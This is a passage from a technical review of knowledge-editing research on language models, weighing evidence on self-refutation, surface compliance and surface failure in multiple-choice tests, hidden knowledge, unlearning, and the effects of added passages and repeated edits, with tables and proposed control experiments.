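| AdaLoRA | 47.3 | 29.2 | 16.4 | 20.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 | 30.8 | 5.4 | 30.1 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 | 29.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| EMMET | 22.9 | 25.9 | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 74.5 | 9.5 | 33.7 |
| CODE | 6.5 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Li and colleagues count only edits for which the model gave the new answer to a direct question, so an editor can't get a low rate just by failing to install the fact. But a single contradictory reply counts against an edit, so the rates are higher than they would be per reply. If a model contradicted itself in 5% of replies, independently each time, about 23% of edits would have at least one contradiction in five replies.

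Surface compliance can also occur without self-refutation. A model that describes cricket and then picks England, without ever mentioning Australia, has chosen the old answer without contradicting itself. The judge would not count that reply as self-refutation, although SA-MCQ is meant to detect this behaviour.

### What the forced answer shows

In the control, Li and colleagues put the new answer at the start of an unedited model's reply, and the rest of the reply contradicted it up to 95.6% of the time. For example, when they forced Qwen to name the Egyptologist James Henry Breasted as the founder of Singularity University, the rest of its reply called this inaccurate and named Peter Diamandis and Ray Kurzweil. Because the model was unedited, it gave the new answer without having learned it.

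The control doesn't show that edited models work this way. An edited model produces the name itself, which requires some change in its weights. The control is more useful as a picture of what an edit would look like if it affected only the first few words. Suppose that a share $w$ of edits were like this and contradicted themselves 95.6% of the time, and that the rest never did. AlphaEdit's 30.8% on Qwen would then imply

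$$w = \frac{0.308}{0.956} \approx 0.32$$

On these assumptions, about a third of AlphaEdit's successful edits would change only the opening words. The same calculation gives 78% for WISE on Qwen, although WISE also produced a lot of repetitive text.

### Does every isolated edit fail?

Li and colleagues make the much stronger claim that a model's existing knowledge inherently rejects any fact installed without a reason for the change, so improving the usual editing methods could help only a little. In an appendix to the same paper, they are more cautious and say that the control does not invalidate all methods that edit weights.

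The cautious version is right, because the control contains no edit and so can't show that every isolated edit must fail. Applying the result to edited models requires assuming that editing leaves the old knowledge in place, which is the point in dispute.

The results for edited models also contradict the strong claim. On Llama, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and EMMET installed isolated false facts, and at least 70% of the successful edits produced no self-refutation, even with several prompts per edit. If the failure is inherent, the large differences between editors and models are hard to explain. For example, WISE went from 19.3% on Llama to 74.5% on Qwen.

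The lower rates for real changes are weaker evidence, because the unedited models could already give many of the new facts. They gave the right answer for about 73.5% of the individual facts behind the two-step questions in that dataset.

Huang and colleagues provide a different kind of counterexample. After each edit, they challenged the model's answer for up to ten turns, with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ROME and MEMIT scored almost as well at the end as at the start. On Llama-2-7B, every method's score fell sharply. The edits in this study replaced errors with true answers, which may fit better with the other facts stored in the model than the false claim that cricket comes from Australia.

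### Giving the model a reason for the change

There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that an explanation makes an edit more stable. When Li and colleagues gave the unedited Qwen model an invented news article explaining the change, its rate of contradicting the forced answer fell from 95.6% to 6.6%. Their editing method, CODE (Causal On-policy Distillation for Editing), tries to put the effect of such an article into the weights:

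1. A language model writes an article that gives a cause for the change and presents the old answer as out of date.
2. The unedited model reads the article and writes several lines of reasoning about the question. CODE keeps the one that makes the new answer most probable, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on it without the article.
3. The copy then writes its own replies without the article. At each token, training moves its probabilities closer to those of the unedited model with the article in view.

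On false facts, the edited model contradicted itself in 6.5% of cases on Llama and 5.8% on Qwen. It also answered more of the individual questions correctly, scoring 85.2% on Llama compared with 41.9% for AlphaEdit.

Li and colleagues then repeated the same training without the articles. Self-refutation rose to 22.7% on Llama and 54.4% on Qwen, so the explanation itself makes a difference, not just the longer training. A low self-refutation rate isn't enough to show success, though. When they skipped step 2 on Llama, 0.9% of the successful edits showed self-refutation, but the model answered only 10.9% of the individual questions correctly.

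A drawback of using CODE to correct errors is that the edited model can cite invented evidence. In one example, it says that ABBA performed *The Unforgettable Fire*, a U2 album, and cites newly found archive material that doesn't exist. To correct Aubert to Hind, an editor should use a real account of how Hind found the asteroid, since nothing about the discovery has changed. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether CODE improves multiple-choice answers given as a single letter, so its effect on surface compliance is unknown.

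### Damage to multiple-choice answering

Damage alone can produce surface compliance. The clearest case is the variant of GLIME that generated most of the new answers but almost never chose them until ordinary chat data was added to its training. It is less clear whether damage also explains the results of Gu and colleagues.

AlphaEdit's scores on general benchmarks, including the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, fell steadily as edits accumulated. Yet AlphaEdit had by far the highest rate of choosing the new answer. If general damage were the main cause of surface compliance, AlphaEdit should have done worst. The benchmarks may still miss a narrower problem, such as trouble matching names to letters.

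In the three-option version of SA-MCQ, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose "uncertain" much more often than the unedited model did. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the edits damaged the model's stability without installing the new fact. The result fits poorly with the idea that the old memory is intact and stronger than the new one, because the model should then choose Aubert. A partly weakened old memory and a partly installed new one could together produce uncertainty, as could damage to the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

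Damage is less likely to explain the self-refutation that Li and colleagues found. Qwen scored 71.95% on MMLU before editing and 72.26% after 90 edits with AlphaEdit. With CaKE, an editor that trains on additional multi-step questions, its MMLU score fell to 39.40%, but its score on CommonsenseQA, which is also multiple choice, fell only from 80.18% to 78.05%. One benchmark is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can still answer multiple-choice questions. A better check is to use the SA-MCQ template on unedited facts.

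A second check is to make each edit alone, on a fresh copy of the model. Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to one model. If the model chooses Hind after a single edit but not after 1,000, then either the later edits damaged its ability to choose or they partly undid the edit about 14 Irene. If it chooses Aubert after a single edit, damage from other edits can't be the reason.

### Which causes support the reading of Gu and colleagues

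Gu and colleagues claim that in surface compliance, the edit changes the model's output without giving it usable knowledge, and that the old memory is still in the weights. The three causes have different implications for these two claims.

A link between the new answer and the subject's name would support the first claim. With such a link, the model would write "John Russell Hind" after "14 Irene" but couldn't use the fact to judge a statement or pick a letter. The link wouldn't establish the second claim, because an edit can create it whether or not the edit also removes the old association.

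If the options revive the old answer, that would support both claims, because the memory must have survived. But the best evidence for revival comes from Xie and colleagues, who kept only facts that the unedited model knew. Many of the old answers in Gu's data, such as Aubert, are probably guesses, with no stable memory for the options to revive.

Damage would weaken both claims, as would the letter and format errors that occur even without editing. In either case, the edit might have replaced the old fact completely, and the model might be unable to report the new one by choosing a letter.

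The studies of negation, prefixes and self-refutation include AlphaEdit, which had the highest choice rate in SA-MCQ, but not RLEdit or UltraEdit, which had much lower rates and may fail for other reasons. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of the Llama model, while the other two changed layers 11 to 15 and 18 to 24. Changes in later layers might have more effect on which words the model writes than on what it recalls about the subject, which would fit the first claim. Running UltraEdit on AlphaEdit's layers would test this.

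Gu and colleagues' reading is plausible for some edits, but their results don't establish it for any particular one. The most useful next experiment, and one of the easiest, is to rerun SA-MCQ on the surface-compliant edits with another astronomer's name in place of the old answer. If the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit then choose Hind, the old answer's presence among the options was the problem. If they still don't, either the edit works only in generation or it damaged the model, and multiple-choice questions about unedited facts can help tell which.

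## Why a model chooses the new answer but does not generate it

In surface failure, the edited model picks Hind over Aubert but doesn't write "John Russell Hind" when asked who discovered 14 Irene. This looks like a fact that the model has stored but can't recall, and models do sometimes recognise answers that they never generate. But the scoring may also have marked a correct reply wrong, the model may have guessed, or it may have rejected Aubert without knowing anything about Hind. What the model wrote instead is the best clue:

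| What the model wrote | Likely explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| "J. R. Hind" | The scoring rejected a correct answer | Score again with a list of alternative names |
| "Aubert" | A lucky guess in multiple choice, or recognition without recall | Swap the options, then replace Aubert with a better rival |
| "Johann Palisa", another astronomer | The options left out the model's favourite answer | Add Palisa as an option |
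| Garbled text | Editing damaged the model's ability to write answers | Ask open questions about unedited facts |

### Correct answers marked wrong

In Gu and colleagues' tests, the LLaMA model edited with AlphaEdit passed 64 more of the 1,000 questions when its answers were scored by a judge than when they were scored by exact match. If both scores cover the same questions, the judge accepted at least 29% of the 220 answers that exact match rejected, and some of those answers may have been wrongly counted as surface failures.

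*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) checked exact match against hand-labelled answers from three models. Exact match recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question. The paper seems to have counted each distinct answer once, and a question can have many correct variants but only one exact match. Exact match would therefore probably miss a smaller share of the correct answers if each question had a single greedy answer.

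Editing can also change how often a model's wording matches the reference answer. In their study of edit locality, Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct ZsRE questions unrelated to the edits and required the exact tokens of the reference answer. The unedited model met this requirement on 0.2% of questions, and on only 0.5% of those where a judge found that its answer agreed with the reference. After 2,000 edits with MEMIT, the overall score rose to about 5%, probably because the edits had taught the model to answer in the dataset's short style.

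### Preferring an answer without knowing it

The same study also used a measure called C-accuracy. For a question such as "Where does Mike work?", Liu and colleagues calculated the probability of the correct answer and of one wrong answer as continuations of the question. The model passed if the correct answer was more probable. C-accuracy is closer to the likelihood margin than to SA-MCQ, because the model wasn't given a list of options or asked to pick a letter.

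They applied this measure and strict matching to 2,000 questions from Multi-CounterFact, after a judge had sorted the questions by whether the unedited model's own answer agreed with the reference. Scores are in percent:

| The model's own answer | Share of questions | Strict match | Correct answer more probable than the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reference | 51 | 35.7 | 97.6 |
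| Disagreed with the reference | 49 | 0.0 | 81.2 |

When the model's answer agreed with the reference, the gap between the two scores mostly reflects wording. In the other row, the model had just given a different answer. Surprisingly, it still preferred the correct answer to the wrong one 81.2% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Preferring an answer to a single alternative requires much less than knowing that answer. The model may have known something about the subject, or the correct answer may have been a more common phrase.

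SA-MCQ also gives only one alternative to the new answer, the old one. A model that guesses at random would pick the new answer in both option orders a quarter of the time. Guessing would therefore turn about 55 of AlphaEdit's 220 generation failures into surface failures, and in about 55 others the model would pick the old answer in both orders. If the model picks the new answer in both orders much more often than the old one on these 220 questions, guessing can't fully explain the surface failures.

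A stable preference for Hind could still come from eliminating Aubert. An edit might weaken the model's association between Aubert and the asteroid without creating one for Hind. Gu and colleagues suspect that editors mostly work by disrupting the old memory, not by precisely overwriting it. To test for this, a researcher can use Karl Ludwig Harding, the counterfactual answer that the dataset already supplies:

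| Options | If the model associates Hind with 14 Irene | If the model only rejects Aubert |
|---|---|---|
| Hind or Aubert | Hind | Hind |
| Hind or Harding | Hind | No stable choice |
| Harding or Aubert | No clear prediction | Harding |

Hind and Harding are the most useful pair because both discovered asteroids, so the model can't choose between them just by picking the astronomer. It could still favour Hind because he discovered more asteroids. The unedited model's choice between the same two names shows how much of the preference existed before the edit.

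If the model writes "Johann Palisa" and then picks Hind over Aubert, the two answers may not conflict, because the model might rank Palisa first, Hind second and Aubert third. If it picks Palisa when he is added to the options, both tests indicate that the edit failed.

### Measuring hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues point out that knowing an answer is wrong doesn't guarantee knowing the right one, so they define knowledge by comparing correct answers with many plausible wrong ones.

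For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including alternative names, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that function, is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, w) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,w)}{|A| \times |W|}$$

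Here $a$ is a correct answer and $w$ is a wrong one. The full definition averages $K_q$ over different wordings of the question, but the study used one wording per question.

External scoring functions use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model writes the answer. Another comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. Internal functions can also use the model's internal states. The study's internal function is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct from incorrect answers. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

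In their worked example, Gemma-2-9B is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
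| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones makes eight pairs. "Volvo" has a higher probability of being written than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" has a higher probability than none of them, so the correct answer wins in 3/8 of the pairs. When the model is asked to judge each answer, the correct answer wins in 5/8, counting the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" as a failure.

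The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so by this definition the model knows the answer perfectly. But $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

### What 1,000 attempts did not produce

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and a judge marked each one correct or incorrect. On 64% of questions, the dataset's answer didn't appear among the samples, so they added it by hand.

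The probe gave a higher $K$ than any external function for every model and question type. The gap averaged 40%, and was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. These differences are relative, so if the best external function gave a $K$ of 0.50, a 40% gap would mean 0.70 for the probe.

The best external function was always the one that had the model judge a proposed answer. It did particularly well on Llama, which is why Llama's gap is so small. Much of what Llama fails to express when it writes an answer therefore shows up when it judges one. This supports recognition without recall as an explanation of surface failure, and Gu's team edited the same Llama model.

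In the most extreme cases, which made up 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the samples also contained no other wording of the correct answer and the model gave the dataset's answer a probability below 1%.

An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be missing from 1,000 independent samples only about 5% of the time, so most of these answers were probably less likely than that. Surface failure can occur even when the new answer is much more probable, because a model using greedy decoding won't write "John Russell Hind" if "Aubert" is even slightly more probable.

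### Why a probe can overstate what the model can use

The probe reads the model's internal state after the model has processed both the question and a candidate answer. In free generation, the prompt contains no candidate answer. A high score for "Volvo Buses" therefore shows that the model's state contains information for recognising the answer, but not that the model could have produced it.

The model may not use that information even when it evaluates a proposed answer. The probe learns from 2,000 labelled questions which patterns in the internal state go with correct answers, but the model's later layers may not use those patterns. Gekhman and colleagues also trained a probe on each layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. To find out whether the model uses a pattern, a researcher would have to change that pattern and see whether the model's answer changes.

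The probe might also have learned something about style. Its correct training examples all matched the dataset's answers exactly, while the incorrect ones were randomly sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely wording more common. The correct answers that the researchers added by hand in the main test also came from the dataset, so a preference for its style would have helped the probe. Style can't easily explain the whole result, though, because those answers had to rank above every wrong candidate, and questions about spouses had more than 200 distinct wrong candidates on average.

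Finally, the definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external function, but the study tried only a few, with prompts that the researchers hadn't optimised. A better prompt might close some of the gap, so a finding of hidden knowledge depends partly on which prompts researchers have tried.

### Answers just below the top

In many cases where a model fails to recall a fact, the correct answer still seems to be among its most probable tokens. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this submerged knowledge. In the paper's example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington State but also gives a high probability to the right answer, Olympia. On questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, the paper reports that LLaMA-3-8B's top token matched the correct answer 17.2% of the time, and that one of its top five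 tokens did so 57.9% of the time.

The second figure is probably much too high, because any token that shares three consecutive characters with the answer counts as a match. For 14 Irene, "Johann", as in Johann Palisa, would match "John Russell Hind" because both contain "Joh". The paper's appendix also gives top-five results for the same model and dataset of 48.3% for popular subjects, 42.4% for less popular ones and 36.9% for obscure ones, which cannot average to 57.9%.

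The prompt also told the model to reply "unsure" if it didn't know, and many of the failures were "unsure" replies. When Tao and colleagues blocked this reply and made the model continue from its next informative token, accuracy on popular subjects rose only from 9.8% to 13.6%. For the larger LLaMA-3-70B, it rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. So some correct answers rank just below the model's first choice, but far fewer than the jump from 17.2% to 57.9% suggests.

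A researcher can look for a near miss after an edit by sampling perhaps 50 replies and counting how many name Hind. The rank of the first token is less useful, because many other names also begin with "John".

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) studies recall in 13 models without using probes. It treats a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. For the fact to count as known, the model must also correctly answer four separate questions about it, two of which reverse its direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first.

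The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding a fact and knowing it, because a model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as encoding the fact but must answer all four recall questions correctly to count as knowing it. If it passed each task and question independently 90% of the time, it would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%.

A comparison of formats in the same study avoids this problem. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reversed question is which band played its first gig there. When GPT-5 had to write the answer, it recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reversed ones. In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The models could therefore recognise some answers that they had trouble writing.

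Calderon and colleagues think that recall fails when a question differs too much from the text in which the model learned the fact. This explanation fits edited facts less well. An editor trains the model to give the new answer to a particular question, and the generation test uses that same question, perhaps with an added instruction. If the edit had worked at all, the model should recall the fact most easily on this question. When a model recognises the new answer but can't generate it in response to this question, the recognition may well come from its original training.

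### What the unedited model already recognised

Many edits correct errors, so the model may have read the right answer during its original training. An unedited model might write "Aubert" but still pick Hind from a list. If the edit then does nothing at all, the edited model will give the same two answers and count as a surface failure. The unedited model's results distinguish this case from two others:

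| Before the edit | After the edit | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "Aubert", picks Hind | Writes "Aubert", picks Hind | The edit changed neither answer |
| Writes "Aubert", picks Aubert | Writes "Aubert", picks Hind | The edit strengthened Hind or weakened Aubert |
| Writes "John Russell Hind", picks Hind | Writes something else, picks Hind | This edit or another one harmed generation |

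Only the middle row gives any reason to think that the edit partly worked. In the constructed example of 1,000 edits, the model had chosen the new answer before editing in 22 of the 39 surface failures.

Comparing the edited model with the unedited one is even more important for surface failure than for surface compliance. In surface compliance, the model writes an answer that it usually didn't write before, so the edit has clearly changed something. In surface failure, the only sign that the edit worked is that the model chooses the new answer, which it might have done without the edit. This is likely to be common, since Gu and colleagues found that the unedited LLaMA model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time.

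Surface failure is more informative about an edit when the new answer is false. If an edit names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft, the model's original training gives it little reason to choose him over Bill Gates. If the model starts choosing Jobs after the edit, it has probably learned something from it, even if it still writes "Bill Gates".

### When the aim is to remove a fact

Developers sometimes use unlearning methods to try to remove a fact from a model, for example because it is private or dangerous. Suppose a developer tries to make a model forget that Stephen King was born in 1947, and the model stops writing the year but still picks it from a list. Recognition would be encouraging after an edit meant to install a fact, but here it suggests that the fact is still in the weights.

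Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found this pattern when they tried to make models forget facts about 200 famous people. One method trained the model to answer questions about these people with a refusal such as "I don't know". It cut the probability of the correct answer by more than half on direct questions and by about a third in fill-in-the-blank sentences, but by only about 5% in multiple choice. Gradient ascent, which trained the model to make text about these people less probable, cut the probability of the correct answer by about half in fill-in-the-blank sentences and by a fifth in multiple choice.

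Ye and colleagues attribute the second result to the tokens involved. Training made "1947" less probable but did not change the probability of the letter A, so the model can still choose 1947 by answering A.

The probability of the correct answer also has less room to fall in multiple choice, because a model that has forgotten everything still gives the correct letter some probability by chance. With four options and a starting probability of 0.90, complete forgetting would lower it to about 0.25, a drop of 72%. Ye and colleagues measured much smaller drops, so this limit is unlikely to explain them.

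A model that still picks King's year of birth from a list may not have retained that fact. If it remembers when his first novels appeared, it could rule out 1920 and 1980 without knowing when he was born. Wrong options such as 1945 and 1949 make elimination harder.

A wrong choice doesn't prove removal either. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), which compares 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, warns that unlearning may only have changed how the model ranks the options, or may have wrecked its ability to write coherent text. The study also tested abilities the model was supposed to keep, and some methods preserved multiple-choice scores fairly well but did much more harm to open-ended answers. After such a method, a model might fail to write King's birth year because it has trouble writing answers in general. Open questions about authors the developer didn't target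 would reveal this.

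## Repeating the test with added passages and after further edits

The plain SA-MCQ test gives an edited model only a question and its options. Gu and colleagues also ran the test with short passages added to the prompt, and again after changing the same facts two more times. They conclude that the passages override edited facts too easily and that repeated edits leave lasting conflicts in the weights. But models usually follow the text in their prompt, and thousands of edits can damage a model's general performance, so both results could have simpler explanations.

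### Four kinds of passage

Each passage is about 60 words long and goes into the information slot of the prompt.

| Passage | How Gu's team made it | Asteroid example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the old answer | The unedited model wrote it | Someone remembers studying radioactive isotopes at college and credits Aubert with discovering 14 Irene |
| Supports the new answer | DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model, wrote it | Hind discovered the asteroid on May 19, 1851 |
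| Irrelevant | DeepSeek-V3.2 expanded randomly chosen facts | Glenternie House is a country estate in the Scottish Borders |
| Supports a third answer | DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote it | Harding discovered the asteroid in 1851 while working at the Göttingen Observatory |

For each question, the team generated five irrelevant passages and kept the three least similar to the other kinds of passage. They then used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another to check that each supporting passage implied its answer and that the irrelevant ones had no link to the new answer. In a manual check of 100 samples, this model was 98% accurate. The filters left 1,000 questions.

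These filters check the claims in a passage, but not whether the different kinds of passage are equally persuasive. The passage for Aubert is a vague reminiscence about an isotope, while the one for Hind reads like an encyclopedia entry. A fairer comparison would use the same text for both and change only the name.

### How the passages change the choice

The table shows how often each model chose the new answer after the first 1,000 edits, in percent.

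| Passage in the prompt | Unedited | AlphaEdit | RLEdit | UltraEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 79.4 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Supports old answer | 14.0 | 5.9 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Supports new answer | 88.5 | 93.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| Irrelevant | 17.6 | 69.4 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| Supports third answer | 31.5 | 53.6 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

Adding a passage that supports the old answer lowers AlphaEdit's rate by 73.5 points and the unedited model's by 19.7. Adding one that supports the new answer raises AlphaEdit's rate by 14.1 points and the unedited model's by 54.8. According to the paper's text, all three editors gain more from this second passage than the unedited model does, but in the table they all gain less. The size of a change depends heavily on a model's starting rate, and AlphaEdit had only 20.6 points left to gain.

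Subtracting the "supports old answer" row from the "supports new answer" row avoids this problem. If both rows cover the same questions, the difference is the minimum share of questions on which changing the passage changes the model's choice. The difference is 74.5% for the unedited model, 73.2% for RLEdit, 74.4% for UltraEdit and 87.6% for AlphaEdit. So RLEdit and UltraEdit left the model about as responsive to passages as before, and AlphaEdit made it more responsive. This comparison is rough because each model's figures may cover a different set of questions.

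The tests with passages also help show whether surface compliance comes from damage to multiple-choice answering. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit pick the new answer about 89% of the time when a passage supports it and about 15% of the time when a passage supports the old one, so they can still match a name to its letter. Their low rates of picking the new answer without a passage must mostly have another cause, such as failing to recall the new fact in this format.

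**Irrelevant passages.** Adding text about a Scottish house cuts the new answer's share by nearly half for the unedited model, RLEdit and UltraEdit, but only by about an eighth for AlphaEdit. These figures fit Gu and colleagues' inference that a successful edit resists distraction. But the old answer is always option A in their printed templates, so if irrelevant text makes a model default to the first option, the new answer's share would fall for reasons unrelated to memory. Running this condition in both option orders would check for that.

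**Passages for a third answer.** Harding isn't among the options, so a model that follows this passage has no correct letter to choose. AlphaEdit's rate falls by 25.8 points, and Gu and colleagues report that edited models choose "uncertain" much more often in the three-option version. They call this "cognitive deadlock", but it could equally be a reasonable response to a passage that contradicts both names. Adding Harding as an option would show whether the model follows the passage or fails to settle on an answer.

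The unedited model's rate falls by only 2.2 points with this passage. The passage might even favor the answer "Hind", because it identifies 14 Irene as an asteroid, and the model had mistaken it for an isotope.

### Weak edit or ordinary reading

When the prompt includes a passage supporting Aubert, the model edited with AlphaEdit switches away from at least 93% of the new answers it would choose without the passage. The prompt instructs the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge, so this may not mean the edit is fragile.

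Unedited models are just as easily swayed by added text. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a one-sentence false claim before each of 450 factual questions, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the claim 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the prompt instead told them to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the claim between 6% and 71% of the time.

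The study also suggests that a model's response to a single passage is a poor measure of how firmly it holds a fact. Four of the five models followed claims about popular subjects almost as often as claims about obscure ones, although they had probably seen the popular facts far more often in training. Popularity mattered more when the model gave its own answer before seeing the claim. In that setting, Claude's rate of following the claim fell to 85.1%, and all five models followed claims about popular subjects less often than claims about obscure ones.

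An added sentence can change a model's answer just by mentioning a different one. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025), one edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, and one of the added sentences says that many athletes move from soccer to other sports. Sentences like this, which mention the new answer without asserting the new fact, raised the rate at which the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer from 1.3% to 40.1%. Sentences that mentioned the old answer cut the success rate of a model edited with MEMIT from 90.9% to 46.4%.

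Showing that an edit is weak requires comparing it with facts that the same model already answered correctly. The model would answer first, then read a passage contradicting its answer and choose again. If it switches from Hind much more often than it switches from well-known facts, the edit is weaker than ordinary memory. Gu and colleagues' unedited baseline can't show this, because it measures how often the model chooses an answer it never gave on its own.

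### Replacing the facts and restoring them

The second experiment has three rounds of 1,000 edits, each starting from the weights that the previous round produced:

1. Install the new answers, such as Hind.
2. Replace them with the counterfactual answers, such as Harding.
3. Install the answers from the first round again.

The table shows how often the model chose the answer installed in that round, with no passage in the prompt.

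| Editor | Round 1 (Hind) | Round 2 (Harding) | Round 3 (Hind again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

Unlike the other two columns, the second shows how often the model chooses a false answer, and Gu and colleagues don't report how often the unedited model would choose it. The alternative was probably still Aubert. If so, a model that had kept Hind from the first round would have had to choose between two names, neither of them Hind. The drop from 41.9% to 8.4% therefore doesn't show that RLEdit's second round was only a fifth as effective as its first.

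Rounds 1 and 3 can be compared, and all three editors score lower in round 3 than in round 1. AlphaEdit keeps about half of its original gain over the unedited model's 33.7%. RLEdit ends below the unedited model. UltraEdit falls by 3.1 points, which is within sampling error for 1,000 questions.

Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to "persistent representational residues", meaning traces of earlier edits that conflict with later ones and make it permanently harder to restore a fact. Their results with passages don't fit this explanation neatly. AlphaEdit's rate was higher in round 3 than in round 1 when the prompt included a passage for the old answer (13.5% against 5.9%), the new answer (96.0% against 93.5%) or the third answer (60.8% against 53.6%). It was lower only with an irrelevant passage (64.6% against 69.4%), and even then it was 7.8 points higher than the round 3 rate with no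 passage. Adding an irrelevant passage, in this case about a country house, should not weaken a lasting conflict that blocks the restored fact.

### Residues or general damage

By the end of round 3, the model has been edited 3,000 times, which can seriously damage it even when no fact is edited twice.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3 and tested it on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The model's scores fell almost to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit. Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to repeated edits gradually distorting a few directions in the weight matrices that carry much of the model's general ability. When they blocked edits from changing those directions, MEMIT's success on ZsRE after 10,000 edits rose from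 0.08% to 83.45%. Edits can therefore fail because of general damage to the model, even when there is no conflict between successive answers to the same question.

Gu and colleagues found such damage too. AlphaEdit's steady decline on MMLU also appears on three language tasks, in charts that run to 20,000 edits. They also measured how far 1,000 edits shifted the log-probability of the unedited model's answers to unrelated questions. The average shift, up or down, was 6.32 for AlphaEdit, 4.71 for RLEdit and 2.46 for UltraEdit. If the logarithms are natural, a shift of 6.32 changes the probability by a factor of about 550. The editors' losses between rounds 1 and 3 rank in the same order, as would be expected if damage caused them. However, three editors are too few to establish a pattern, and AlphaEdit also had the most to lose.

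Damage to recall could explain much of the loss, but damage to the models' ability to answer multiple-choice questions can't, since all three still choose the new answer at least 88% of the time in round 3 when a passage supports it.

A control within a single model would separate the two explanations:

- Split the target facts at random into a repeated group and a fresh group.
- In rounds 1 and 2, edit the repeated group as before, and add edits to unrelated facts to bring each round to 1,000.
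- In round 3, install the true answers for both groups in mixed batches, then test both.

General damage affects both groups equally, because they share the same weights. If the model chooses the new answer less often in the repeated group, the earlier edits to those facts caused the difference. If the rates are equal, there is no sign of residues.

Older experiments give little reason to expect a large drop in success from editing the same fact again. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared changing a fact once with changing it twice. On GPT-J, the success rate fell from 100% after a single change to 99.8% after the second with ROME, and to 99.6% with MEMIT. With MEND, it was 95.9% after the second change. An edit counted as successful if the latest answer was more probable than an earlier one, which is an easier test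 than SA-MCQ.

The same study also changed facts and then restored them, using questions with several correct answers, such as which awards a person has won. Restoring one correct answer nearly always worked, but with MEMIT on GPT-J, 57% to 72% of the other correct answers ended up less probable than before any editing. This lasting side effect is probably not a trace of the intermediate answer, because editing with several correct answers at once reduced the figure to 2% to 4%.

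The claim that the loss is permanent is also doubtful. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversed chosen edits without access to the original weights by shrinking the parts of the edited matrix that carried them. They found that edits were separable when there were only a moderate number. Developers who keep a copy of the round 1 weights can reload it instead.

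### Choosing between memory and a passage on unedited facts

Editing can also change how a model treats passages about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 other facts that the unedited model knew well. Some passages agreed with the model's memory. Others contradicted it with a true update, a plain false claim, or a false claim that appealed to an unsupported authority. For a question $q$ and passage $c$, the measure is

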